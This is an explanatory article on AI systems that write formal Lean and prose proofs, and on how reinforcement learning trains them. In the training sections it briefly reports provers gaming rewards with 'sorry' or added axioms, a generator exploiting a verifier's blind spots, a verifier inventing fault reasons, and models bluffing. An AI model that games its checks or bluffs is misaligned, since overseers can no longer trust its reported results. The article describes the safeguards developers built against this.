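# Superhuman AI mathematicians and what they mean for verified software

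## Proofs a computer can check, for theorems and for programs

An AI mathematician is a computer system that finds proofs of mathematical statements. By late 2026 such systems prove theorems at research level and beyond, and they write many of their proofs in formal languages, which are exact enough for another program to check every step. Software engineers can use the same skill, because anyone who can state precisely what a program should do can also try to prove that the program does it. Researchers have done this for a few operating systems, compilers and chips, but the proofs used to take experts years. If machines can write such proofs cheaply, much more software could come with one.

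To judge this work, we have to ask whether a proof is valid, whether it proves the statement people had in mind, and whether that statement matters to whoever relies on the theorem or the program. A computer can check that a proof is valid almost entirely by itself, but a valid proof is worth very little if it proves the wrong statement.

### Proofs for people and proofs for machines

Mathematicians usually write a proof as prose with symbols in it, meant to convince other mathematicians. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Logical Verification* (Baanen, Bentkamp and colleagues, 2026) calls this an informal proof and points out that phrases like "it is obvious that" and "without loss of generality" shift some of the work onto the reader. The reader can usually do that work, but sometimes nobody can because the step is false. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026) remarks in *Calabi-Yau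 at 50* that even the best journals have published papers that are wrong.

A formal proof is written in a precise logical language, with fixed rules for what may follow from what. It spells out every step, so a program with no mathematical insight can check it. Logicians wrote formal proofs on paper long before computers existed, but the work is so tedious that people now nearly always use a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal statements and proofs. Nicolaas de Bruijn and his colleagues began the earliest work on proof assistants in the 1960s. Well-known ones today include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean in 2013, and it is now the most popular among mathematicians.

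Proof assistants earned their reputation by checking proofs such as those of the four-colour theorem (four colours suffice for any map) and Kepler's conjecture on the densest packing of spheres. Both proofs were too complex for any person to verify alone, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* dates the formal proof of the four-colour theorem to 2005 and that of Kepler's conjecture to 2014.

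In a proof assistant, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of text. An author can write the statement first and put the word `sorry` where the proof should go. Experts had carefully vetted a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before anyone had a proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified an AI-written proof in November 2026.

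The statement has to be checked separately from the proof. The Lean reference manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not whether it is the statement the user intended. For example, any number divided by zero is zero in Lean, because its designers found it convenient for every function to return some value on every input. "1/0 = 0" is therefore a theorem in Lean with a valid proof, but it would mislead a reader who took the symbols in their usual sense.

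### The kernel and the library

People rarely write out a formal proof in full. They write tactics, which are commands that either prove the current goal or break it into smaller goals, and the proof assistant works out the detailed proof behind each command. Tactics can be large, sophisticated and full of bugs. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, protects the user by checking the finished proof before accepting it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, explains this design by the "de Bruijn criterion", which says that a user can ignore mistakes made during the search for a proof, however complicated, and rely on the checker alone.

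Proof assistants suit AI well because a language model can guess wildly and fail many times without making the proof that finally passes any less trustworthy. The kernel is also software, though, and can have faults. In *Riemann con leche*, Lean developer Breitner (2026) recommends running important proofs through several independently written checkers, because AI models became good at finding such faults in 2026.

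Even a faultless kernel checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Lean lets anyone add an axiom, which is an assumption that needs no proof, and a bad axiom can make every statement provable, including false ones. Baanen and colleagues describe a paper submitted to a 2020 conference on certified proofs, which was rejected after a reviewer derived a contradiction from one of its axioms. A revised version of the axiom was later proved as a theorem. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and an ordinary proof should show at most three standard ones. The list also shows any leftover `sorry`.

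Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, saves its users from having to prove everything from axioms each time. Volunteers write it, and human reviewers read every contribution before accepting it. Rothgang's *Growing mathlib* counted about 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions, with 650 contributors and 53 reviewers. An AI system can cite Mathlib's theorems and use its definitions, which specialists have already debated. This helps ensure that a statement means what it should. Mathlib's coverage follows its volunteers' interests. Yang-Hui He notes that in January 2026 it had perfectoid spaces, which belong to the frontier of number theory, but no Bessel functions, which physicists use every day.

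### One example, line by line

Reversing a list twice gives back the original list. Baanen and colleagues use this fact to teach proof by induction, and a version for lists of whole numbers takes only a few lines. In Lean's notation, `[]` is the empty list, `x :: rest` is a list whose first element is `x`, and `++` joins two lists end to end.

```lean
def rev : List Nat → List Nat
  | []        => []
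  | x :: rest => rev rest ++ [x]

theorem rev_append (xs ys : List Nat) :
    rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil            => simp [rev]
  | cons x rest ih => simp [rev, ih]

theorem rev_rev (xs : List Nat) :
    rev (rev xs) = xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil            => rfl
  | cons x rest ih => simp [rev, rev_append, ih]
```

The first three lines are a program that reverses a list of numbers (`Nat`). If the list is empty, the program returns an empty list. Otherwise, it reverses everything after the first element and then puts the first element at the end. Given [1, 2, 3], it reverses [2, 3] to get [3, 2], then puts 1 at the end to get [3, 2, 1].

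The main theorem, `rev_rev`, is at the bottom. The part before `:=` states that `rev (rev xs) = xs` for any list `xs` of numbers, and the part after it is the proof. The word `induction` splits the proof into two cases. The `nil` case is the empty list, which `rfl` (short for reflexivity) proves because both sides compute to `[]`. The `cons` case is a list `x :: rest`, where we may assume that the theorem already holds for the shorter list `rest`. This assumption is the induction hypothesis, called `ih` in the code. Every list can be built from the empty list by adding one element at a time, so these two cases cover all the infinitely many lists.

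In the `cons` case the tactic `simp` simplifies the goal by rewriting it with the facts in square brackets, along with basic facts from the library. On paper the calculation would look like this:

```
rev (rev (x :: rest))
  = rev (rev rest ++ [x])        definition of rev
  = rev [x] ++ rev (rev rest)    rev_append
  = [x] ++ rest                  definition of rev, and ih
  = x :: rest
```

The second step uses the middle theorem, `rev_append`. Reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the opposite order, and the proof is again an induction. Without this helper the main proof can't continue, because the `[x]` sits between the two uses of `rev` and the induction hypothesis no longer applies. There is no rule for choosing a helper, and the kernel can only check a proof that somebody has already found. Baanen and colleagues write that finding the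 right inductions and theorems can take thought and creativity, and a course handout, *Discovering and Generalizing Lemmas* (2025), uses the same example to teach that skill.

Proofs also expose mistakes in programs. In August 2025, Weird (2025), a beginner, posted *reverse_reverse definition* on Lean's forum after failing to finish this proof. The definition read `xs ++ [x]` where it should have read `reverse xs ++ [x]`, so the function only moved the first element to the end. Applying it twice leaves [1, 2] unchanged, so a test on a two-element list would have passed, but it turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 1, 2]. The theorem was false, so no proof existed. Weird corrected the definition and completed the proof within the hour.

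### From theorems to verified software

`rev` is a program that a computer can run, and the theorem `rev_rev` guarantees a property of it for every list. Testing would check only the lists somebody tried.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or chip meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do or must never do. The logician Jeremy Avigad describes the work as two jobs, writing the specification and then showing that the artifact meets it. Either can go wrong. For example, `rev_rev`, the property that reversing a list twice gives back the original, is a rather poor specification for reversal, since a function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies it. A better one is `rev_append`, the property that reversing two joined lists gives the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. If we also require that a one-element list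 stays the same, only true reversal meets the specification.

The specification can also be another program. Lean's library contains a reversal function that runs faster than `rev` but is harder to reason about. An engineer can use `rev` as the specification and prove that the faster function returns the same result for every list.

All such guarantees rest on a trusted base, which is everything that has to be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. For `rev_rev` as a piece of mathematics, the trusted base is the logic, the kernel, and the definitions and statement as written. Running `rev` adds to it. Lean's `#reduce` command computes results slowly with the kernel, while `#eval` uses a faster interpreter that the proof does not cover, and both depend on the processor and the compiler that built them. Most software isn't written in Lean. To prove something about a program in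 C or machine code, someone first needs a semantics, a mathematical model of what the language or processor does when it runs code, and the semantics becomes part of the trusted base. Researchers have verified the operating system kernel seL4 (the core of an operating system, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel) and the C compiler CompCert this way, and AMD and Intel have used proof assistants to verify some of their designs.

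So there was good reason to expect that skill at proving theorems would carry over to software. The connection is especially close in Lean, where a proof is itself a kind of program. A proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and the kernel checks proofs with the same machinery that checks the types of ordinary functions. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), a position paper, lists programs with formal specifications alongside logic as settings for mathematical reasoning by AI, and Avigad tells computer scientists that advances in the technology carry over to verifying hardware and software. A system that has learned to choose an induction and invent a helper like `rev_append` has learned skills used constantly in verification. It is less clear from first principles whether those skills are enough, because nothing like Mathlib exists for a company's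 payroll system.

### What "graduate-level" and "superhuman" mean

A graduate-level proof is one that a university would expect a doctoral student to produce, but people often apply the label "graduate-level" to other kinds of work. Yang-Hui He, who wrote problems for FrontierMath, a well-known test of AI systems, places some of its tiers at advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate level. The answer to each problem is a single exact number, so a system can score well without writing a proof.

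The term "superhuman" is even less precise. The phrase "superhuman AI mathematician" spread in large part through *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, a talk that the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora gave at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in September 2025, and *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (Mols, 2025), an article about his ideas. The idea is older. Fortune (2026) traces the word "supermathematician" to the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who reasoned in 2020 that computers had passed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and so should pass them at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He recalls that mathematicians took this for a joke because it extrapolated from two data points, but he now thinks the prediction was too cautious.

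In its weakest sense, "superhuman" means faster and cheaper than experts. Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reported that the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said at the Heidelberg forum that AI was already getting results in a day or two that would have taken a person months. The word can also mean better than the best expert on given problems, as when chess programs beat the world champion. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, states that AI has reached this point in proving and validating results, but takes this as a premise and asks how mathematicians should respond. The most demanding sense is the ability to settle what experts could not. Solving an open problem doesn't always show this ability, since some problems, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, are open mainly because no one has tried to solve them.

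A system can be superhuman in one of these senses and not in another, and some definitions mix them. The essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* calls a system "vastly superhuman" only if it can produce a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours whenever a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. This definition is mostly about speed. A system that met it would solve a great many open problems, but it wouldn't have to answer any question that would take a person longer than a decade.

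Arora's talk challenged two beliefs behind the doubts about such systems. The first is that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits machines. The theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. If this limits machines, it equally limits people who work from those axioms, and they still seem able to do mathematics. The second belief, that a model can't get past the human-written text it learned from, is harder to dismiss by argument alone. Princeton's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, the abstract of another of Arora's talks, lists possible ways around this: models that generate their own training material, learn by trial and error, and use formal verification to check which attempts were right.

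## How models learn to write formal proofs

Arora's suggestions for moving beyond human-written text can be combined in one training loop. The model receives a formal statement and writes all or part of a proof, which the proof assistant accepts or rejects. Training uses that verdict as a reward, making the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones. This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward.

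The loop makes up for a shortage of examples. Mathlib's 230,000 theorems are very little text by the standards of language models, and Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says a lack of human-written formal proofs had held the approach back. The article announced AlphaProof, which combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle followed in 2025 and used the same kind of reward.

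### From a statement to a reward

For example, a model might be given the formal statement that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, and write 32 candidate proofs. In one, it tries induction without the necessary helper theorem. Lean reports that a goal is still open, and the proof scores 0. In another, it states and proves the helper theorem, then uses it to finish the induction, and the proof scores 1. Nobody has to read either proof, and a proof that doesn't compile gets no credit even if its idea is good.

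Developers can use these verdicts in a simple process called expert iteration. The current model attempts the statements it hasn't yet proved, and the developers add the accepted proofs to the training data, train the model further on the larger collection, and repeat. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 first with expert iteration and then with reinforcement learning, which also uses the failed proofs. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model attempted 256 statements 32 times each, so Lean judged 8,192 proofs.

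A model that never succeeds never earns a reward, so the loop needs a starting point. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, break hard problems into steps, and a much smaller prover with 7 billion parameters tried to prove each step. They kept the problems that the small prover couldn't solve whole but whose steps it had all proved, and joined the proofs of the steps into complete proofs. This gave them only hundreds of examples with worked reasoning, but those were enough to start reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion parameters. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), a Princeton-led group that includes Arora, had an easier start with *Goedel-Prover-V2* because they could train first on proofs that DeepSeek's provers had written.

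Training of this kind strengthens whatever earns the reward, including tricks, so the checking program has to reject proofs that contain `sorry` or rely on an added axiom. In *Seed-Prover*, ByteDance's Seed team (2025) also built safeguards into its interface to Lean to stop certain complex tactics from producing false positives. Developers sometimes add a second reward for a proof's structure. Ren and colleagues noticed that their model often planned a series of lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove a larger one) and then wrote a proof that didn't use them. They penalised such proofs early in training, and accuracy improved, especially on theorems that needed many steps.

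### Where millions of statements come from

The training loop needs formal statements but not their proofs. Prose problems are far more plentiful than formal ones, so developers train a model to translate prose problems into formal ones, a process called autoformalisation. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about one million problems. AlphaProof then spent weeks proving or disproving millions of formal problems.

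Many translations are wrong. Lin and colleagues tested two translation models on 300 competition problems. Their own model translated 228 correctly, and the earlier Kimina-Autoformalizer translated 161. They also had people examine a sample of the problems that provers had failed to solve in an older dataset. Over 80% were mistranslated, so much of the apparent difficulty came from bad translation.

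A wrong translation can still be useful for training. Suppose a textbook exercise is to show that *n* divided by *n* is 1, with *n* assumed to be positive, but the translation covers every natural number *n*. In Lean, 0/0 is 0, so the formal statement is false. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and it could disprove this one by setting *n* to 0. The proof would be valid and the reward correct, because both concern the formal statement rather than the original exercise, and AlphaProof would get some practice at checking edge cases. Lin and colleagues similarly add the negations of false statements to the training data.

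This tolerance has limits. If a mistranslation gives a theorem contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and the model learns little beyond how to spot the contradiction. Lin and colleagues therefore keep only translations that Lean can read and that a language model judges faithful. *Aristotle* (Harmonic team, 2025) describes a later filter. Where the source included a human proof, a model judges whether the formal proof matches it, and the team discards those that don't. When the goal is to solve a particular problem, a wrong statement of it is useless. People translated the problem statements by hand when AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and Aristotle attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

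### What a group of attempts teaches

A reward of 1 says little by itself. On an easy statement it is routine, and on a hard one it is precious. The method that Ren and colleagues used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), handles this by comparing each attempt with the other attempts at the same statement. Older methods train a second model to predict the expected reward, and GRPO does without it. For *G* attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

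```
A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

With 8 attempts, of which Lean accepts 2, the numbers are:

```
mean                 2/8 = 0.25
standard deviation   √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43
accepted proof       (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73
rejected proof       (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58
```

The update then moves the model's parameters θ in proportion to these advantages:

```
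θ  ←  θ + η × (1/G) × Σ A_i × ∇ log π(proof_i | statement)
```

Here π is the probability the model gives to a proof, the gradient ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of π fastest, and η sets the size of the update. The update makes the two accepted proofs more likely and the six rejected ones less likely. In practice GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can shift the probabilities. The same advantage applies to every word of an attempt, so a clumsy detour in an accepted proof is reinforced as much as the decisive step, and the model can learn to favor the step over the detour only after many attempts.

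The size of the push depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs avoid dividing by it, for instance by adding a tiny constant.) The model therefore learns nothing from statements it always proves or never proves. Hard statements usually end up in the top row. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 92% of groups of 8 contain no accepted proof, as do about 72% of groups of 32.

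So developers choose statements by difficulty. Lin and colleagues train on those with a success rate above zero and at most 75%. The ByteDance team drops anything the model proves more than a quarter of the time, and *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a prover trained on statements with 2 to 16 successes in 32 attempts. Nobody seems to have settled on the best cut-offs. The formula also varies. Lin and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, following other researchers who found that standard GRPO introduces a length-related bias. Without that division, the advantages in the example above would be +0.75 and −0.25.

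Choosing by difficulty works only if there are enough statements of the right difficulty, and which statements qualify changes as the model improves. Lin and colleagues therefore create new ones. When a proof attempt fails, they use a Lean command to extract the goals it left open, which become smaller problems. They also ask a general language model for easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. Seed-Prover's training set includes easier variants too. Harmonic gets new problems with almost no extra work by taking intermediate goals that a search has proved and presenting each to the model as if it had been the original problem.

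Lin and colleagues found that late in training the model solved more problems on its first try than before but fewer within 32 tries, because its attempts had become more similar. They partly restored the variety by averaging the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from.

### Searching one step at a time

Provers differ in how much of a proof they write before Lean checks it. AlphaProof and Aristotle write one tactic at a time. After each tactic, Lean returns the new goals, and the system selects which line of proof to pursue. In the terms used in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaProof's state is the current goal and the facts already proved, its actions are tactics, and its reward is 0 or 1.

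The result looks like a game tree with two kinds of branching. Several tactics may apply to a goal, and one that works is enough. A tactic such as `induction` may split the goal into several, and then the system has to prove them all. Aristotle's search looks for the most promising tactic and, among the goals that tactic creates, turns to the hardest one, so that it discovers a hopeless line early. To choose tactics it uses a variant of the formula that guided AlphaZero, whose standard form is

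```
score = value + c × prior × √(visits to the goal) / (1 + visits to the tactic)
```

The value is the estimated chance that the tactic leads to a proof, and the prior is how strongly the model favoured it in advance. The fraction shrinks each time the search tries the tactic, which shifts the search towards tactics it has tried less. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. In Aristotle, a single language model supplies both the tactics and the value estimates. The version used for the IMO has over 200 billion parameters.

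The Harmonic team added two features to the basic scheme. When two routes lead to the same goal, the search works on that goal only once. It can also try to disprove any goal it reaches. This second feature helped Aristotle find counterexamples to four exercises in the mathematician Terence Tao's Lean textbook, which were false as written.

### Writing the whole proof, then repairing it

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover write an entire proof before Lean checks any of it. The ByteDance team argues that single steps are too small for high-level reasoning. A model that writes the whole proof can first reason at length in ordinary language, which helps a lot. On PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a hard North American undergraduate contest, DeepSeek's large model solved 49 of 658 problems with written reasoning and 16 without it, with 1,024 attempts per problem in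 both cases.

One wrong line makes a whole proof fail, so Lin and colleagues trained their model to read Lean's error messages and fix its own proofs. During reinforcement learning, half of the tasks were to write a new proof and half were to repair one. On miniF2F, a set of mostly school-competition problems, their model with 32 billion parameters solved 88.1% within 32 attempts, and two rounds of repair raised this to 90.4%. Their model with 8 billion parameters solved 84.6% without repair, slightly more than the 82.4% solved by a DeepSeek model 80 times as large.

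Repair brings a modest gain on miniF2F because that benchmark was already nearly solved. It helps more on hard problems. Seed-Prover solved one problem from the 2022 IMO by revising its attempts, which took the equivalent of generating 64 to 256 whole proofs, compared with 8,192 without revision.

Neither searching for a proof step by step nor writing whole proofs is clearly better. The Harmonic team points out that the lead on benchmarks had alternated between the two approaches for two years, and that Aristotle and Seed-Prover reached the gold-medal standard at the same IMO.

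### Proof through lemmas

Both of those systems broke problems into lemmas. In Lean, a plan of this kind can be a proof with holes. Here is one for the fact that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even:

```lean
theorem consecutive (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h1 : n % 2 = 0 ∨ n % 2 = 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : n % 2 = 0 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h3 : n % 2 = 1 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
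  exact h1.elim h2 h3
```

The plan states that *n* is even or odd, that the result holds if *n* is even, and that it holds if *n* is odd. The last line combines these three facts. Lean can confirm that the combination works before any `sorry` is replaced with a proof. Each `sorry` is then a small, separate problem. DeepSeek-V3 wrote sketches like this for the small prover to complete.

Seed-Prover goes further and collects lemmas before it has a plan. In its most compute-intensive setting, it starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem, for example that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After several days it has several thousand proved facts, which it ranks by relevance, length and how rarely its proof attempts succeeded. Lemmas that were hard to prove often turned out to be crucial. It then uses a few hundred of the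 best to attempt the main problem.

Aristotle starts from an informal proof, rewrites it as a chain of lemmas with very short proofs, translates the statements into Lean and passes them to its proof search. If the theorem is still unproved, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved and revises the list. The informal proof doesn't have to be correct. In its informal proof for one IMO problem, Aristotle confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. Formalizing the proof exposed the gap, and the system filled it while keeping the main idea.

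### Training on the problem itself

Training can also continue after the system receives the problem it has to solve. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof generated variations of each contest problem, tried to prove them, and used each success to reinforce its model until it solved the original. The variations differ in difficulty, so the model may be able to prove a special case when the full problem is still too hard, and that proof may contain a usable idea. This extra training takes time. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the Google DeepMind systems took up to three days on some problems.

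AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. The geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. The full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), the paper acknowledged that AlphaProof was still limited on other kinds of difficult problem.

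During an attempt, Aristotle also retrains on the records of its searches for the main problem and its lemmas. Before the contest, the Harmonic team found that this retraining let the model solve difficult problems that the original couldn't solve with the same amount of search. It helped most on problems with unfamiliar definitions, where Mathlib has few ready-made theorems and the model has to learn which basic steps combine well.

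The main results of the five systems are below. The PutnamBench totals differ because the collection grew and some problems didn't run in older versions of Lean.

| System | How it writes proofs | miniF2F | PutnamBench | IMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Step-by-step search, training on variants | – | – | 2024: 3 of 6, plus 1 by AlphaGeometry 2 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs, trained on subgoals | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) | 49 of 658 (1,024 attempts) | – |
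| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Whole proofs with repair | 90.4% (32 attempts) | 86 of 644 (184 attempts) | – |
| Seed-Prover | Whole proofs with lemmas and repair | 99.6% | 331 of 657 | 2025: 4 of 6 by the deadline, 5 later |
| Aristotle | Step-by-step search with lemmas, retraining | – | – | 2025: 5 of 6 |

The scores aren't directly comparable because the systems used very different amounts of computing power. They still show how quickly the field moved, since the entries from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to Aristotle span only April to October 2025. The IMO results of Seed-Prover and Aristotle include a geometry problem that a separate engine solved outside Lean.

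### General models take over

All five systems were built on the assumption that a language model needs special training before it can write good Lean. That was true in 2025. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench ranking from January 2026. By then, OpenAI's general model GPT-5, allowed ten tool uses, had solved 28 of the 672 problems, while Seed-Prover 1.5, a specialised successor to Seed-Prover, had solved 581.

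By October general models had caught up. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested unmodified models in a simple loop that let them edit a Lean file, read the errors, search Mathlib and try again. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems, and the other two can't be solved as stated. General models lead by more on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or above. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90, against a published score of 34 for the specialised prover Leanstral 1.5. Even DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model with downloadable parameters, solved 43. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, it solved 50, as many as the original AlphaProof, for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem.

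Better models account for only part of this. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in *LEAP* on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest. When it wrote each proof in a single pass, it solved none in 128 attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialized for writing Lean proofs, also solved none. As an agent that could split problems into lemmas and respond to Lean's errors, the same Gemini model solved all 12. Aristotle solved 9. Hilbert, which pairs Gemini with Goedel-Prover-V2, solved only 4, so having a specialist write the Lean was no advantage over a good agent that used Lean's errors to revise its proofs.

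Another test by Kung and colleagues suggests why. They gave Gemini a correct prose proof for each of a set of olympiad problems and asked it only to translate the proof into Lean. With or without the proof, its success rate within 128 attempts was 20% on the easier half and 3.3% on the harder half. Gemini's trouble was writing long stretches of valid Lean without feedback. Specialised provers get that feedback mostly during training, whereas an agent gets it while working on the problem.

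The case against specialised provers is strong but has gaps. Moalla and colleagues took the specialists' scores from earlier publications and didn't rerun them with equal budgets, and many of those models are older and far smaller. "General-purpose" is also a loose term, because the companies behind the leading models disclose little about their training, which may well include rewards from Lean. If so, the separate prover has become unnecessary, but the same training loop is still used in building the general model.

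The line between specialist and general systems has also blurred. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes an agent with a second model that turns prose proofs into Lean sketches, and AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's 2026 successor to AlphaProof, is built around a general model. Mathematicians still use specialist systems. In October, *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026) credited Aristotle with the first proofs of several results in additive number theory, found without human guidance and verified in Lean. One of the paper's authors then studied those proofs and wrote new ones for publication, borrowing some of Aristotle's methods.

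## How models write proofs in ordinary mathematical language

A general reasoning model can also write its proofs in prose, as mathematicians do, but Lean cannot check them. No program can accept or reject a prose proof with certainty, so reinforcement learning has no ready-made reward, and the model gets no error message when it makes a mistake.

For a while developers rewarded the final answer instead. Many contest problems ask for a number, which a program can compare with the known one. But a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and a problem that begins "prove that" may have no numerical answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained this way still often write invalid proofs and often judge invalid proofs to be correct. *MathArena* (2025) tested models on newly released competitions and found a similar gap between final answers and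 proofs. The best models, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, outperformed the top 1% of human participants, yet models scored below 40% on the proofs of the 2025 IMO.

### Generate, criticise, revise

The usual remedy is a loop in which a model writes a proof, checks it for mistakes in a separate session, and then rewrites it. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. The model might argue that n² + n + 41 is prime because no prime below 41 ever divides it. It's true that no prime below 41 divides it, but this proves the number is prime only when it is below 41², or 1681, because a number that is 1681 or more could be a product of primes that are all at least 41.

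A critic receives the problem and the argument, and should return a description of this gap. The reviser receives all three texts. It can't close the gap, because the statement fails at *n* = 40, which gives 1681 = 41 × 41. The best it can do is return this counterexample.

Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used carefully written prompts to build a loop in which a model checks and revises its proofs. With any of the three models that did best in *MathArena*, the loop solved five of the six IMO problems. Since the models were the same, much of what they had lacked was a way to find and repair their own errors.

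The separate session matters because a model can recognise flaws it had overlooked once it sees the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong conclusion. Shao and colleagues also found that when their generator wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found faults.

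### Training the grader

Huang and Yang used existing models without further training, while Shao and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that grades proofs. They collected 17,503 olympiad-style proof problems, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians grade a sample of those proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. During training, the verifier received more reward the closer its grade was to the expert's.

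A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low mark and inventing the reason. So the team trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults in the verifier's report exist and justify the mark. Once this check became part of the reward, the meta-verifier's average score for the reports' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before.

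| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Problem, proof, marking rules | List of faults, mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Meta-verifier | Problem, proof, verifier's report, marking rules | Faults in the report, score for its quality |
| Generator | Problem, marking rules | Proof, its own report on the proof, its own mark |

The generator's reward covers both the proof and the report. If *s* is the verifier's mark for the proof, *s′* the generator's own mark and *m* the quality of its report, then a correctly formatted response earns

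```
reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m
```

With a perfect report, the generator receives a reward of 1 for a correct proof that it marks as correct. For a worthless proof, it receives 0.24 if it correctly scores the proof 0, and nothing if it scores the proof 1.

This scheme depends on the verifier. A generator trained against a fixed verifier can improve by making mistakes that the verifier misses, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on the generator's newer and harder proofs. To label each proof, they collected many independent reports on it and used meta-verification to confirm the faults. This process entirely replaced human marking in the last two rounds, and the team checked the labels and found that they agreed well with expert judgement.

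For hard problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, writing a report each time. It pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of these reports, preferably ones that describe faults, and writes a new proof from every pair. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. If the model detects a flaw in only one check out of twenty, the chance that it misses the flaw in 64 independent checks is less than 4%, but repeated checks don't help with a flaw it never detects.

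Mathematicians who assessed the results judged that the model had solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, which it attempted after the contest. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90.

### Aletheia and research problems

Feng and colleagues built Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, on Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Aletheia's generator proposes a solution, the verifier checks it, and the reviser repairs faulty solutions and sends them back to the verifier. The loop stops when the verifier accepts a solution or the system reaches a preset number of attempts.

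Aletheia often returns no answer, which its developers consider a strength because experts have little time to check answers. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems in FutureMath Basic, an internal set of doctoral-level exercises. More than 82% of those answers were correct, giving it an overall score of about 46%.

The loop's benefit seems to come from more than extra computing power. Feng and colleagues tested Deep Think on 13 problems that Aletheia had solved. Using the same underlying model and about twice the computation, Deep Think solved eight. The comparison favours Aletheia, though, because it included only problems Aletheia had solved.

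### Gold medals in 2025, full marks in 2026

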